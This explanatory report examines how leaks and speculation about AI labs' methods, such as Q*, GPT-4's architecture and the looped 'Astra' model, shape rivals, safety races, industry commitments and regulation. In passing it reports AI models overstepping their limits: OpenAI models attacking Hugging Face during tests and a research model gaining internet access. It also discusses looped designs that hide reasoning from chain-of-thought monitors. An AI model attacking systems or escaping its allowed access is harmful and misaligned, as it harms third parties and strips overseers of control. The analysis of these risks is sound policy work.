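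Many other researchers had followed the same guesses. Of ten well-known papers that tried to match or reproduce o1 between October 2024 and January 2025, six relied on tree search, step-by-step grading or both: the first part of *O1 Replication Journey* from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, OpenR, LLaMA-Berry, Alibaba's Marco-o1, a tree-search project at Renmin University and Microsoft's rStar-Math. The second part of *O1 Replication Journey* and Renmin's next paper relied mainly on distillation from existing reasoning models. Only R1 and Kimi k1.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published on the same day, used large-scale reinforcement learning on final answers, and only they matched the full o1 on mathematics. Ten papers are not a complete count, but they suggest that the guesses led more groups away from that method than towards it.

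Those groups did get some useful results. rStar-Math raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a standard mathematics test from 58.8% to 90.0%. The guesses led to techniques that work in a narrow field at small scale, and an academic group with few chips would test them under those same conditions.

### Which disclosure helped most

The 2023 leak probably didn't help DeepSeek much. It disclosed that OpenAI was making progress in mathematics, but competitors could already read about that interest in OpenAI's own papers. The guesses pointed at two techniques that were already prominent in published research, so DeepSeek didn't need a rumour to try them, and it later abandoned both. The clearest trace of the leak is a June 2024 paper by researchers in Singapore, who named their own search method Q*.

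The launch post was more useful to competitors because it reported that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and that the gains continued as OpenAI used more computing power for training and for answering. In the printed examples, the model backtracked in ordinary text within a single chain, which suggested that it didn't need an external search program. The R1 paper describes o1 as the first model to improve by lengthening its chain of thought, and says that how to do this effectively is still an open problem.

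DeepSeek's own earlier work probably mattered more than either. It had published its training algorithm in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1. Rewarding individual steps worked slightly better there than rewarding only the final answer, so the company had its own reasons to try both. It released a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1's launch. A company starting from nothing would have struggled to find the method, gather the problems and train a model in that time. DeepSeek hasn't published a history of its decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's post changed its plans or merely encouraged it to spend more on them.

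If this is right, the most useful fragment in the Q* affair was one OpenAI released on purpose. Companies have to say something about a new product to sell it, and competitors can learn as easily from a chart in an advertisement as from an anonymous source.

### The GPT-4 architecture leak

The best-known leak about GPT-4 was far more detailed. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight parts with 220 billion parameters each. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis published a specification close to a recipe: about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, 16 "experts" of about 111 billion parameters each, and about 13 trillion training tokens.

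Both accounts describe a mixture of experts. In this design, each layer contains several blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so the model can store far more parameters than it uses at any one time. One account gives 8 experts of 220 billion parameters each and the other gives 16 of 111 billion, but the totals are nearly the same, at 1,760 billion and 1,776 billion. In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive also mentioned a figure of about 1.8 trillion for OpenAI's largest model. This may confirm the total, or Nvidia may have repeated a number already in circulation. If the figure of 120 layers is also right, Astra would have at most about 240 layer steps, since Pachocki later said that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

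Several companies soon released models of this type. Mistral published the weights of Mixtral in December 2023, less than six months after Hotz's remark. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Grok-1, whose weights xAI released in March 2024, also uses two of eight experts, and Databricks' DBRX, released the same month, uses four of 16.

The design was much older than the leak, although the sequence looks like copying. Google researchers had described it for language models in 2017 and used it in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021. Google's GLaM, also from 2021, already used two experts per token, so Mistral could have taken that choice from Google's papers. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, co-wrote a DeepMind study in 2022 on how such models improve with size, so he had relevant expertise before the company was founded.

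The leak could have made rivals more confident in the design. Most of the open models of early 2023, including Meta's Llama, had no experts, and a manager might reasonably have concluded that the design wasn't worth the effort. News that the strongest model in the world used it would weaken that view. However, no company has said publicly that the leak changed its plans, and later designs moved away from the leaked one. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 256 small experts in most of its layers and sends each token to eight of them, plus another expert that processes every token.

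The reported specification of GPT-4, which was public in the summer of 2023, was nearly a recipe, but it also didn't give competitors GPT-4's abilities. Few could afford to train the model it described. Mistral compared Mixtral with GPT-3.5, the previous generation, because Mixtral had 47 billion parameters rather than the 1.8 trillion reported for GPT-4.

### OpenMythos

The draft blog post about Claude Mythos that leaked in March 2026 revealed nothing about the model's architecture. In April the developer Kye Gomez published OpenMythos, a program that implements a guess about it, and labelled it an independent reconstruction based on public research and speculation. Gomez guessed that Mythos uses recurrent depth, so OpenMythos has a few ordinary layers at the beginning and end and a single layer between them that runs up to 16 times. Users can choose sizes from one billion to one trillion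 parameters, but the weights are random numbers, so anyone who wants a working model has to supply the data and pay for the training.

An independent developer ran the smallest version on a home computer to see whether the program at least behaved as expected from the research behind it. After one pass through the repeated layer, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after 16 passes at 35% of positions. After 12 passes it matched at 96%, so the repeated passes changed the prediction, which gradually settled. The developer then trained small versions without a constraint that stops the signal from growing at each pass, and they stopped learning within 20 steps. An attempt to run the billion-parameter model with 24 passes failed because the program stores a separate small adjustment for each of its 16 passes and has none for a seventeenth.

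These tests confirmed that Gomez had implemented published ideas correctly. No test of OpenMythos could show whether Anthropic uses those ideas, because that would require comparing it with a design Anthropic hasn't released.

A wrong guess about Anthropic could still have helped a competitor, because a hint's value to a rival depends more on whether the technique works than on whether the rumour named the right company. Five months later, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. A company that had experimented with OpenMythos in April would therefore have had a head start on OpenAI's reported design, whatever Mythos's actual architecture.

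The way Z.ai developed similar hacking abilities also suggests that the architecture of Mythos wasn't the important secret. According to the model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model that Anthropic had compared with Mythos, Z.ai reused the base model of GLM-5.2 and got every improvement from post-training, the later stages in which a developer trains a model on chosen tasks. Z.ai added that the hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. If the model card is accurate, Z.ai caught up without changing its architecture.

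### GLM-5.4 and the Astra report

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, changed its architecture in its next model, GLM-5.4, which it announced on 23 November 2026, 83 days after the Astra report. GLM-5.4 was the company's first looped model. Z.ai published the design in a blog post, without a technical report. *LoopTitan* (2026), a research paper from the same month on looped models with experts, cites the post. Maier (2026) describes the design in detail in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*.

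GLM-5.4 has about 750 billion parameters and 78 layers. The first 26 layers run once, the next 28 run twice and the last 24 run once, which makes 106 layer steps per token, 36% more than without the loop. Z.ai didn't train the model from scratch. It took the existing GLM-5 base model, inserted the loop and continued training. By Maier's account, it had to solve three problems on the way:

- The numbers inside the model grew from one pass to the next, so later layers received inputs unlike any they had met in training. Z.ai added a gate that decides, for each token and pass, how much of the new result to keep.
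- A second pass would have doubled the memory the model needs for earlier tokens. Z.ai made the second pass reuse entries from the first and gave it a small memory of its own, covering only the last 128 tokens.
- The base model selects which earlier tokens to consult. Z.ai found that the second pass could reuse the selection from the first with almost no loss.

Z.ai tested the idea by training a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, with and without the loop. The looped version took about 10% more computing power to train. It scored 30.4% on the 2025 AIME, against 19.2% for the version without the loop, and 56.3% on a test of graduate-level science, against 47.6%. It also produced between 2% and 15% fewer tokens. Z.ai published no comparable results for GLM-5.4, so, as Maier points out, its claim to match models three or four times the size can't be checked. Even if Z.ai did imitate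 OpenAI, it isn't yet clear how much it gained.

The Astra report contained none of the information that Z.ai needed for these three changes, and it did not specify what kind of loop to build. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) compares seven ways of looping, which differ in whether the developer repeats whole layers or only parts of them, and in what order. The researchers tested between two and 32 passes on models of 70 million to 500 million parameters. Gains shrank as the number of passes grew, and quality eventually fell. Seven designs with five possible numbers of passes make 35 combinations, not counting the choices about how to handle memory and keep training stable.

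Published research also conflicted on the most important choice, whether to train a looped model from scratch or convert a finished one. The Nanbeige LLM Lab's *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that training from scratch worked significantly better. Z.ai converted a finished model because it believed that looped models trained from scratch fall behind ordinary ones with the same training budget. Nanbeige had also found that sharing memory between passes made its model worse, whereas Z.ai found a form of sharing that it was happy with. A company that had only copied the published method would have built something different from GLM-5.4.

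Still, the report that OpenAI had used looping in its most important model provided evidence that open research lacked. The looped language models with published details were small: 3.5 billion parameters for the model by Geiping and colleagues, 2.6 billion for the larger version of ByteDance's Ouro, and about 3 billion for Nanbeige's. Nobody outside the leading companies knew whether the technique was worthwhile at hundreds of billions. The report suggested that it might be, and could have persuaded Z.ai to risk a flagship model on it.

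### What the dates can prove

Companies and universities were already working on looped models well before September 2026. Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 project by researchers at the Korean institute KAIST, Google and elsewhere, uses a small router to set how many times each token passes through a shared block. According to Raschka, ordinary models did best at the smallest size in its experiments, but looped ones caught up and often did better at larger sizes. Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layer steps. In China, Sina's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026) reports that the start-up FaceMind submitted a paper in June 2026 on looped world models, which predict how a scene will change. Its founder said he began exploring such designs around 2022. *LoopTitan* lists a May 2026 paper on combining loops with experts, the kind of model that Z.ai had.

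Another looped model came out that autumn, three days before GLM-5.4. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, is a small model that runs 12 of its 24 layers three times. Willison (2026) remarked in *GLM-5.4* on seeing two such announcements within a week.

| Date | Model or event | Layers that repeat | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Universal Transformer | 1 | varies by token |
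| February 2025 | Geiping and colleagues' model | 4 of 8 | operator chooses |
| July 2025 | Mixture-of-Recursions | a shared middle block | varies by token |
| October 2025 | Ouro (2.6 billion parameters) | all 48 | 4 |
| July 2026 | Nanbeige4.2-3B | all 22 | 2 |
| 1 September 2026 | Report on Astra | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| 20 November 2026 | Inkling 2 Mini | 12 of 24 | 3 |
| 23 November 2026 | GLM-5.4 | 28 of 78 | 2 |

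Nanbeige's model, which came out in July, and FaceMind's paper both came before the leak, so it can't have inspired them. But a release after the leak doesn't prove influence, because a company that had been working on loops since the spring might have finished in November anyway.

A rival's announcement soon after a leak can slightly raise the odds that the leak influenced the rival. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the leak influenced Z.ai and that it didn't. They put the probability that Z.ai would announce a looped model within twelve weeks at 30% if the leak influenced it and, because the field was so active, at 15% if it didn't. The announcement should then raise their estimate of influence from 50% to 67%. If they think Z.ai was going to release a looped model that autumn anyway, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the announcement barely changes their estimate.

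Z.ai added the loop to a finished model, which takes much less time than training a new one, so it is more plausible that the leak influenced its work. But Z.ai says it tested the loop at four sizes, from 1 billion to 750 billion parameters. If it ran those tests one after another, starting on the day of the leak, it had less than three weeks for each, and it also had to train the model for its final tasks and prepare it for customers. This tight schedule suggests that the work began earlier, and perhaps the leak affected only the decision to apply the loop to the flagship. Dated training records or testimony from Z.ai's engineers could settle the question, but neither is public.

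### Computing power, data and unwritten know-how

Sceptics doubt that the idea behind a method is what holds rivals back. GLM-5.4 depends on a base model that was very expensive to train. Z.ai's model card for it, *GLM-5*, gives 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any token, and 28.5 trillion tokens of training data. A common rule of thumb puts the computing power for training at six operations per active parameter per token:

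$$6 \times (40 \times 10^{9}) \times (28.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7 \times 10^{24}$$

A company that learned the words "recurrent depth" from a news article, and had no such model, would still have had to do the work of developing one.

Training methods and data can also matter more than the loop. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes an experiment on Ouro in which researchers changed only the reinforcement learning. When they rewarded the model's predictions at every pass instead of only the last, its score on a mathematics test rose from 71.6% to 86.0%. Nanbeige's base model scored 63.8% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 47.6% for the previous version, but the lab also improved its training data when it added the loop, so the gain can't be credited to the loop alone.

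The survey also shows that looping can make a model better at one task and worse at another. In one comparison, a model that ran 12 layers twice averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, while a model with 24 separate layers averaged 29.3, but the looped model was worse at predicting ordinary text. A rival that copied the design without knowing what the original developer wanted from it might end up with a model that is worse at the tasks the rival cares about.

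Inkling 2 Mini is an example of mixed results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents looping as a way to reach the right answer with fewer tokens. But Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that in independent tests, the model used about 38% more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B, an unlooped model with the same overall score. Inkling needed far less computing power per token, so it cost about a sixth as much per task as Qwen. However, OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna scored higher than Inkling for about a quarter of the price.

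Copying a method also takes practical knowledge that nobody writes down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser in the early 1970s, and found that none had succeeded from published articles alone. They all needed contact with somebody who had already built one. Software is easier to copy than a laser, but similar problems occur. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, tried to run Nanbeige's published model on an Apple computer and had to fix five bugs before it would start. The model then ran out of memory on long tasks because its second pass doubles peak memory use. Halloran had these problems even with the finished weights, which provide much more than a leak about a design does.

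OpenAI's researchers described something similar with o1. Brown told Sequoia Capital that much of the research leading up to it hadn't worked out, and that it was easy to say a model should think for longer and much harder to make one do it. Hunter Lightman recalled that the breakthrough came from a model trained with "a bunch of fixes and changes". A competitor who had heard only the general idea would have had to rediscover most of those fixes.

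These points weaken the claim that a fragment lets anybody copy a method, but they apply much less to the strongest competitors. Z.ai already had a large base model, years of training data and engineers who could diagnose a growing signal between passes. It reported that adding a loop to the smaller test model took only about 10% more computing power. For such a company, the main obstacle may well be choosing which of many promising ideas to test next, and a one-line leak can influence that choice.

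Thinking Machines Lab has since made imitation easier than any leak did. It released the weights of Inkling 2 Mini and a research version whose number of passes users can change, and published measurements of both. Without written reasoning, the research version could solve problems that would take a person 37 seconds when it used three passes, up from 16 seconds with one. Its chains of thought became shorter but stayed readable, and it showed no clear increase in sabotage. A developer who wants to build a looped model can now start from a working one and check how each added pass affects what overseers can read.

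## Whether beliefs about a rival's methods lead developers to take more risk

A rumour about a competitor can change how carefully a company works, even if its engineers learn nothing from it. Managers who believe that a rival is about to overtake them may shorten safety tests, release a model early or accept a design that is harder to oversee. Pachocki's warning about a race started by confused reporting depends on this effect. Evidence that companies copy their rivals' techniques would not be enough to show it, because a company can adopt a technique and still test it as thoroughly as before. A company can also halve its testing while keeping its own architecture.

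### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Every team has to decide how much speed to give up for safety. The model has five quantities:

- $n$ is the number of teams.
- $c$ is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely.
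- $\mu$ sets how much skill matters. If it is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that cutting precautions rarely changes who wins.
- $s$ is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- $e$ is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, which is full rivalry, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at $1 - e$ and a disaster at 0.

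Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can win only by keeping its own safety below $s - \Delta$. Winning is then worth less than $s - \Delta$ to it, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The second team has no reason to cut its precautions as long as

$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)s, \quad \text{or} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

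The leader can therefore sustain a safety level of $\Delta/e$, up to the maximum of 1, so a smaller lead allows less safety.

### Why more knowledge can raise the danger

Teams in the model may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. For two teams in full rivalry, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | $\mu = 1$ | $\mu = 2$ | $\mu = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
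| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 23% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rival's can't tell whether cutting precautions would win it the race. If it would have won anyway, cutting them only makes its own AI more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams realise that they need to take more risk to win. But a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, so this danger shrinks quickly as $\mu$ grows. When capabilities are public, even a highly skilled team cuts its precautions if its rival is close behind, and when $\mu$ is large, two teams are close together more often than they are both weak.

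Public knowledge can also lower the risk. If both $e$ and $\mu$ are 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when everyone's capability is public and 78% when each team knows only its own. With $\mu$ at 2, increasing the number of fully rival teams that know nothing about capability from two to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%.

### What a false rumour does

Armstrong and colleagues didn't consider false beliefs, but the effect of one follows from their rule for the leader. If two teams are in full rivalry and the leader is 0.6 ahead, it can keep its safety at 0.6 and still win, so the chance of disaster is 0.4. If the leader then believes a false rumour that the rival has found a better method and the lead is only 0.2, it cuts its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 0.8. The leader would have won anyway, so it gains nothing from the extra risk.

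A rumour that makes the rival look weak can also be dangerous. Suppose the same leader comes to believe that it is 0.9 ahead and raises its safety to 0.9. This slows it so much that the rival can win with any safety level below 0.3. If the rival knows this and chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win, the chance of disaster is just over 0.7. If it doesn't know, it may cut its precautions more than it needs to, which raises the risk further.

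Overconfidence occasionally improves safety, though. If the leader's true lead is 0.2 but it believes the lead is 0.6, an informed rival can win with safety just under 0.4, which is higher than the 0.2 a well-informed leader would have chosen.

Much of the alarm over Astra was about OpenAI's precautions rather than its skill. In the model, a rival speeds up as much by cutting its safety by 0.3 as by becoming 0.3 more capable. Suppose two equally capable companies both keep their safety at 0.8 because of an informal understanding. Competition alone would drive two equal and fully hostile rivals to zero safety, so something outside the model, such as conscience or fear of regulators, must be holding them back. One company hears, wrongly, that the other has dropped to 0.5, and drops to 0.5 itself to keep up. The other company then sees a real cut and has a reason to match it, which would make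 the false report true even though neither company had learned a new technique.

### Races that depend partly on luck

In this model, the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They modelled two states competing to build a dangerous military technology and kept most of the earlier assumptions: capability is random, each unit of safety costs a unit of performance, and a disaster harms both sides equally. But a state with performance $k_1$ (its capability minus its safety) beats one with performance $k_2$ only with probability

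$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1) + \exp(mk_2)}$$

The number $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.2 ahead in performance wins 55% of the time if $m$ is 1 and 88% if $m$ is 10.

Making capabilities public leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness ($m$), or how much a small advantage improves a state's chance of winning, was above about 6. Below that, a small cut in safety improved a state's chance of winning too little to justify it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end of a race or when a technology is a small step from an existing one.

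Nobody has measured how much a lead affects which AI company wins in the end. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken each other, which suggests that a small lead has little effect. But a company whose leaders expect AI to speed up AI development, as Pachocki does, may think that a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up. Such a company would be the most likely to take more risk in response to rumours about a close rival.

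A leak about a method may also change how decisive companies think the race is. Both states in the model know this value, $m$, but real companies have to guess it. The report that OpenAI's most important model used looping made a speculative technique look more dependable. A rival might then expect its efforts to produce results more reliably, and sacrifice more safety for speed, even if its estimate of OpenAI's lead stayed the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that, for this reason, unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the risk.

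In the basic versions of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness add to the risk too, states chose less safety, because each received only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version fits AI companies better, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during tests, before any company had won the race.

### The missile gap

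In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In October 1957, the month the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that its factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the US hurried to build its own. By 1961, when American officials learned that the estimates were wrong, the US had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

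Fear of a surprise attack also led the US to accept a greater risk of accidents. The Air Force began keeping some bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board, so that Soviet missiles couldn't destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961 one of these planes broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which produced a nuclear explosion.

By 1965 the US had over 1,000 missiles, most of them added after it learned in 1961 that the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union didn't exist. The false belief helped to start the programmes, but military lobbying and a wish for superiority helped to keep them going. President Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs that cast doubt on the gap, but he kept them secret, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. OpenAI faced a similar choice about how much of Astra's design to reveal.

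The comparison fails in other ways. Khrushchev exaggerated on purpose, whereas OpenAI played down the Astra report. Competitors can test a rival's model once it is on sale, so a false belief about its abilities may last only days rather than four years. False beliefs about unreleased models, or about how carefully a company built a released one, can last much longer. The US also responded mainly by building more of a weapon it understood, while an AI company that fears a rival may skip tests on a system it doesn't understand.

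### Decisions that companies have linked to competitors

OpenAI apparently launched ChatGPT when it did partly because of a rumour. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that word had spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Managers then told staff to launch one within weeks, using an existing model. Anthropic did have an unreleased chatbot, so the rumour was true, but it concerned a product rather than a method.

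Google's response to ChatGPT is clearer evidence of a change in attitude to risk. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to get its ethics reviewers to approve products faster. But Google was reacting to a product anybody could try rather than to a rumour.

Fear of imitation has influenced how much reasoning companies show. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from pressure to make it presentable, and secondarily to prevent distillation. OpenAI's own monitors could still read the text. Looping may present a harder choice because, as Kahn points out, obscuring part of a model's reasoning also makes the model harder to distil. A company that believes its rivals are distilling its models on a large scale therefore has a reason to prefer a less readable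 design, although OpenAI hasn't given this as its reason for using one.

Some safety policies refer to competitors directly. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A rumour about a rival's method shouldn't meet those conditions, but OpenAI decides whether they are met.

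Anthropic went further in early 2026, when it dropped a binding commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safety controls. Foxxelabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*, an anonymous web page and therefore a weak source, attributes the change to competition. Anthropic similarly explained that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic thus justified loosening a safety commitment by what its rivals might do, but it was responding to competition in general, not to a report about anyone's method.

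Pachocki gave a competitive reason for one of OpenAI's riskiest projects, its research towards AI that improves itself. The company believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noted that OpenAI also admits it doesn't yet know how to fully achieve this safely. Kahn found Pachocki's argument circular because it recommends building more powerful AI to defend against the dangers of powerful AI.

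### Fears and conduct after the Astra report

Many people inside the companies fear a race. In July 2026, before the leak, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that described "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. The signers included Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Micah Carroll, who works on OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, wrote after the leak that a race caused by a false belief about neuralese would be "incredibly stupid".

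The best-documented changes in conduct that autumn were towards caution. OpenAI had already announced new safeguards and a slower pace in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these changes to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a further pause in training and evaluation from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Both companies were responding to misbehaving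 models, and neither cited a rival's method.

These pauses show that a company can slow down despite competitive pressure. They don't rule out harm from the Astra rumour, because a company that shortened its tests after reading it would be unlikely to disclose it. Three months is also a short time to look for effects.

Other evidence suggests that the rumour hasn't started the race Pachocki feared. That race should produce models with many passes, but the looped models that Z.ai and Thinking Machines Lab released in November use only two and three passes respectively. At least one researcher at a competitor had also taken Pachocki's correction into account. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that he wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but was worried about a gradual slide towards many loops.

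A model that nobody can supervise may also be less attractive than people who fear a race assume. Carroll expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, Mowshowitz argues that irresponsible developers would soon have the same problem, because people won't want to use a system that has become unreliable and that they can't monitor. But Mowshowitz also doubts that companies will keep to shallow looping if deeper looping works better.

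### Proposals for a joint limit

Companies could reduce the danger of false beliefs about each other's precautions by publicly agreeing on those precautions. The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* made only non-binding recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that could discuss the subject, published a brief in January 2026, also titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

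The Astra report led to calls for firmer commitments. Korbak, then still at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading company trained a large unmonitorable model would be one of the darkest of the current AI era, and asked companies to commit to preventing it. Wang called for several companies to commit to avoiding neuralese, and Carroll called for shared bounds on monitorability. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it didn't specify, unless it had new ways to show that a model would stay aligned in unfamiliar situations.

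Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, argued that chain-of-thought monitoring was certain to fail eventually, and that coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique was a bad strategy. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this was no reason to break a useful technique early, when nobody had a long-term replacement.

Their disagreement affects what a joint commitment should cover. A limit on the number of passes would be easy to state but would miss other causes of hidden reasoning, such as better pretraining. A limit on how far monitorability may fall would cover every cause and let companies switch to other monitoring techniques, but the companies would need to agree on a test. The November study that Pachocki helped supervise measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control what they write in one. The researchers called both measures imperfect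 proxies for monitorability.

Before September's alarm, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already begun wider talks about a standards body that would test advanced models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The talks followed a July proposal for such a body by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In mid-September, ABC News reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both thought development needed to slow down (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). On 29 September, six American companies signed a White House accord with voluntary commitments on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

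OpenAI made its most specific proposal around the beginning of December, when it called for developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before taking AI past agreed thresholds. The first check would be on monitorability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company did not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the check. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back on its own can fall behind its rivals, and that shared rules would give each company a clearer idea of what its rivals had to do. Such rules would directly address the false beliefs in the two-company example, but only if the companies could check that the others were following them.

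Rivals may be able to work on such checks without revealing much. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) finds that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly well suited to cooperation between hostile countries. It compares such cooperation to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed surveillance planes over their territory.

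A leading company could also offer something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. OpenAI could, for example, share safety techniques with a company that agreed to limit looping. But all six companies that signed the White House accord are American, so a monitorability limit among them would leave out Chinese developers such as Z.ai.

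## Whether speculation misdirects lawmakers and regulators

A voluntary agreement can't bind companies that refuse to sign it, so many people who fear a race want governments to set the limits. But American officials, like the public, mostly learn about undisclosed methods from press reports, researchers' posts and whatever the company publishes. When OpenAI released Astra, no federal agency or outside body had a required role in overseeing it, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out.

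Speculation misdirects officials if they spend time or make rules on a false or minor claim, and a better-supported problem gets less attention than it otherwise would. Speculation that only alarms them does not meet this definition. The loss of attention is the hardest part to establish, because nobody can observe what the officials would have done without the speculation. A scare about one model may also lead a committee to spend more time on AI overall, in which case the better-supported problem may lose nothing.

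Defenders of open speculation can also reply that a wrong detail sometimes leads officials to a real problem. Whether this excuses the error depends on what the officials then do about the problem.

### The Q* letter

Reuters published the most alarming version of the Q* story on 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Reuters hadn't seen the letter. Its sources described the letter as one of several reasons the board dismissed Altman.

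IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q\** relays a report in The Verge that soon disputed this. The Verge's source said that the board never received such a letter and that OpenAI's research progress had nothing to do with the dismissal. Understanding AI observed that later reporting hadn't connected the dismissal to Q\* either. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Researchers could still have written a letter that never reached the board, but nobody has published one.

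The evidence for a threat to humanity was thin, because the only reported ability was grade-school mathematics. IBTimes UK reported that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, criticised the coverage and saw no evidence that anything OpenAI was developing would lead to "any of the doom scenarios". He also doubted that OpenAI's researchers had ideas nobody else was pursuing.

No widely reported bill, hearing or regulator's request concerned Q*, though officials did respond to the upheaval at OpenAI. In December 2023 the British competition authority invited comments on whether Microsoft had gained control of the company. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors. European negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act about two weeks after the Reuters story about Q*, but they had been arguing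 over rules for general-purpose models for months.

The rumour did reach a court in February 2024, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in California and repeated the report of the letter in his complaint. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology didn't cover artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Musk asked the court to rule that GPT-4 had already reached that level, as had Q* or other models in development. To rule on Q*, a judge would have had to classify a system that outsiders knew only by its code name. Musk withdrew the suit in June, before any ruling.

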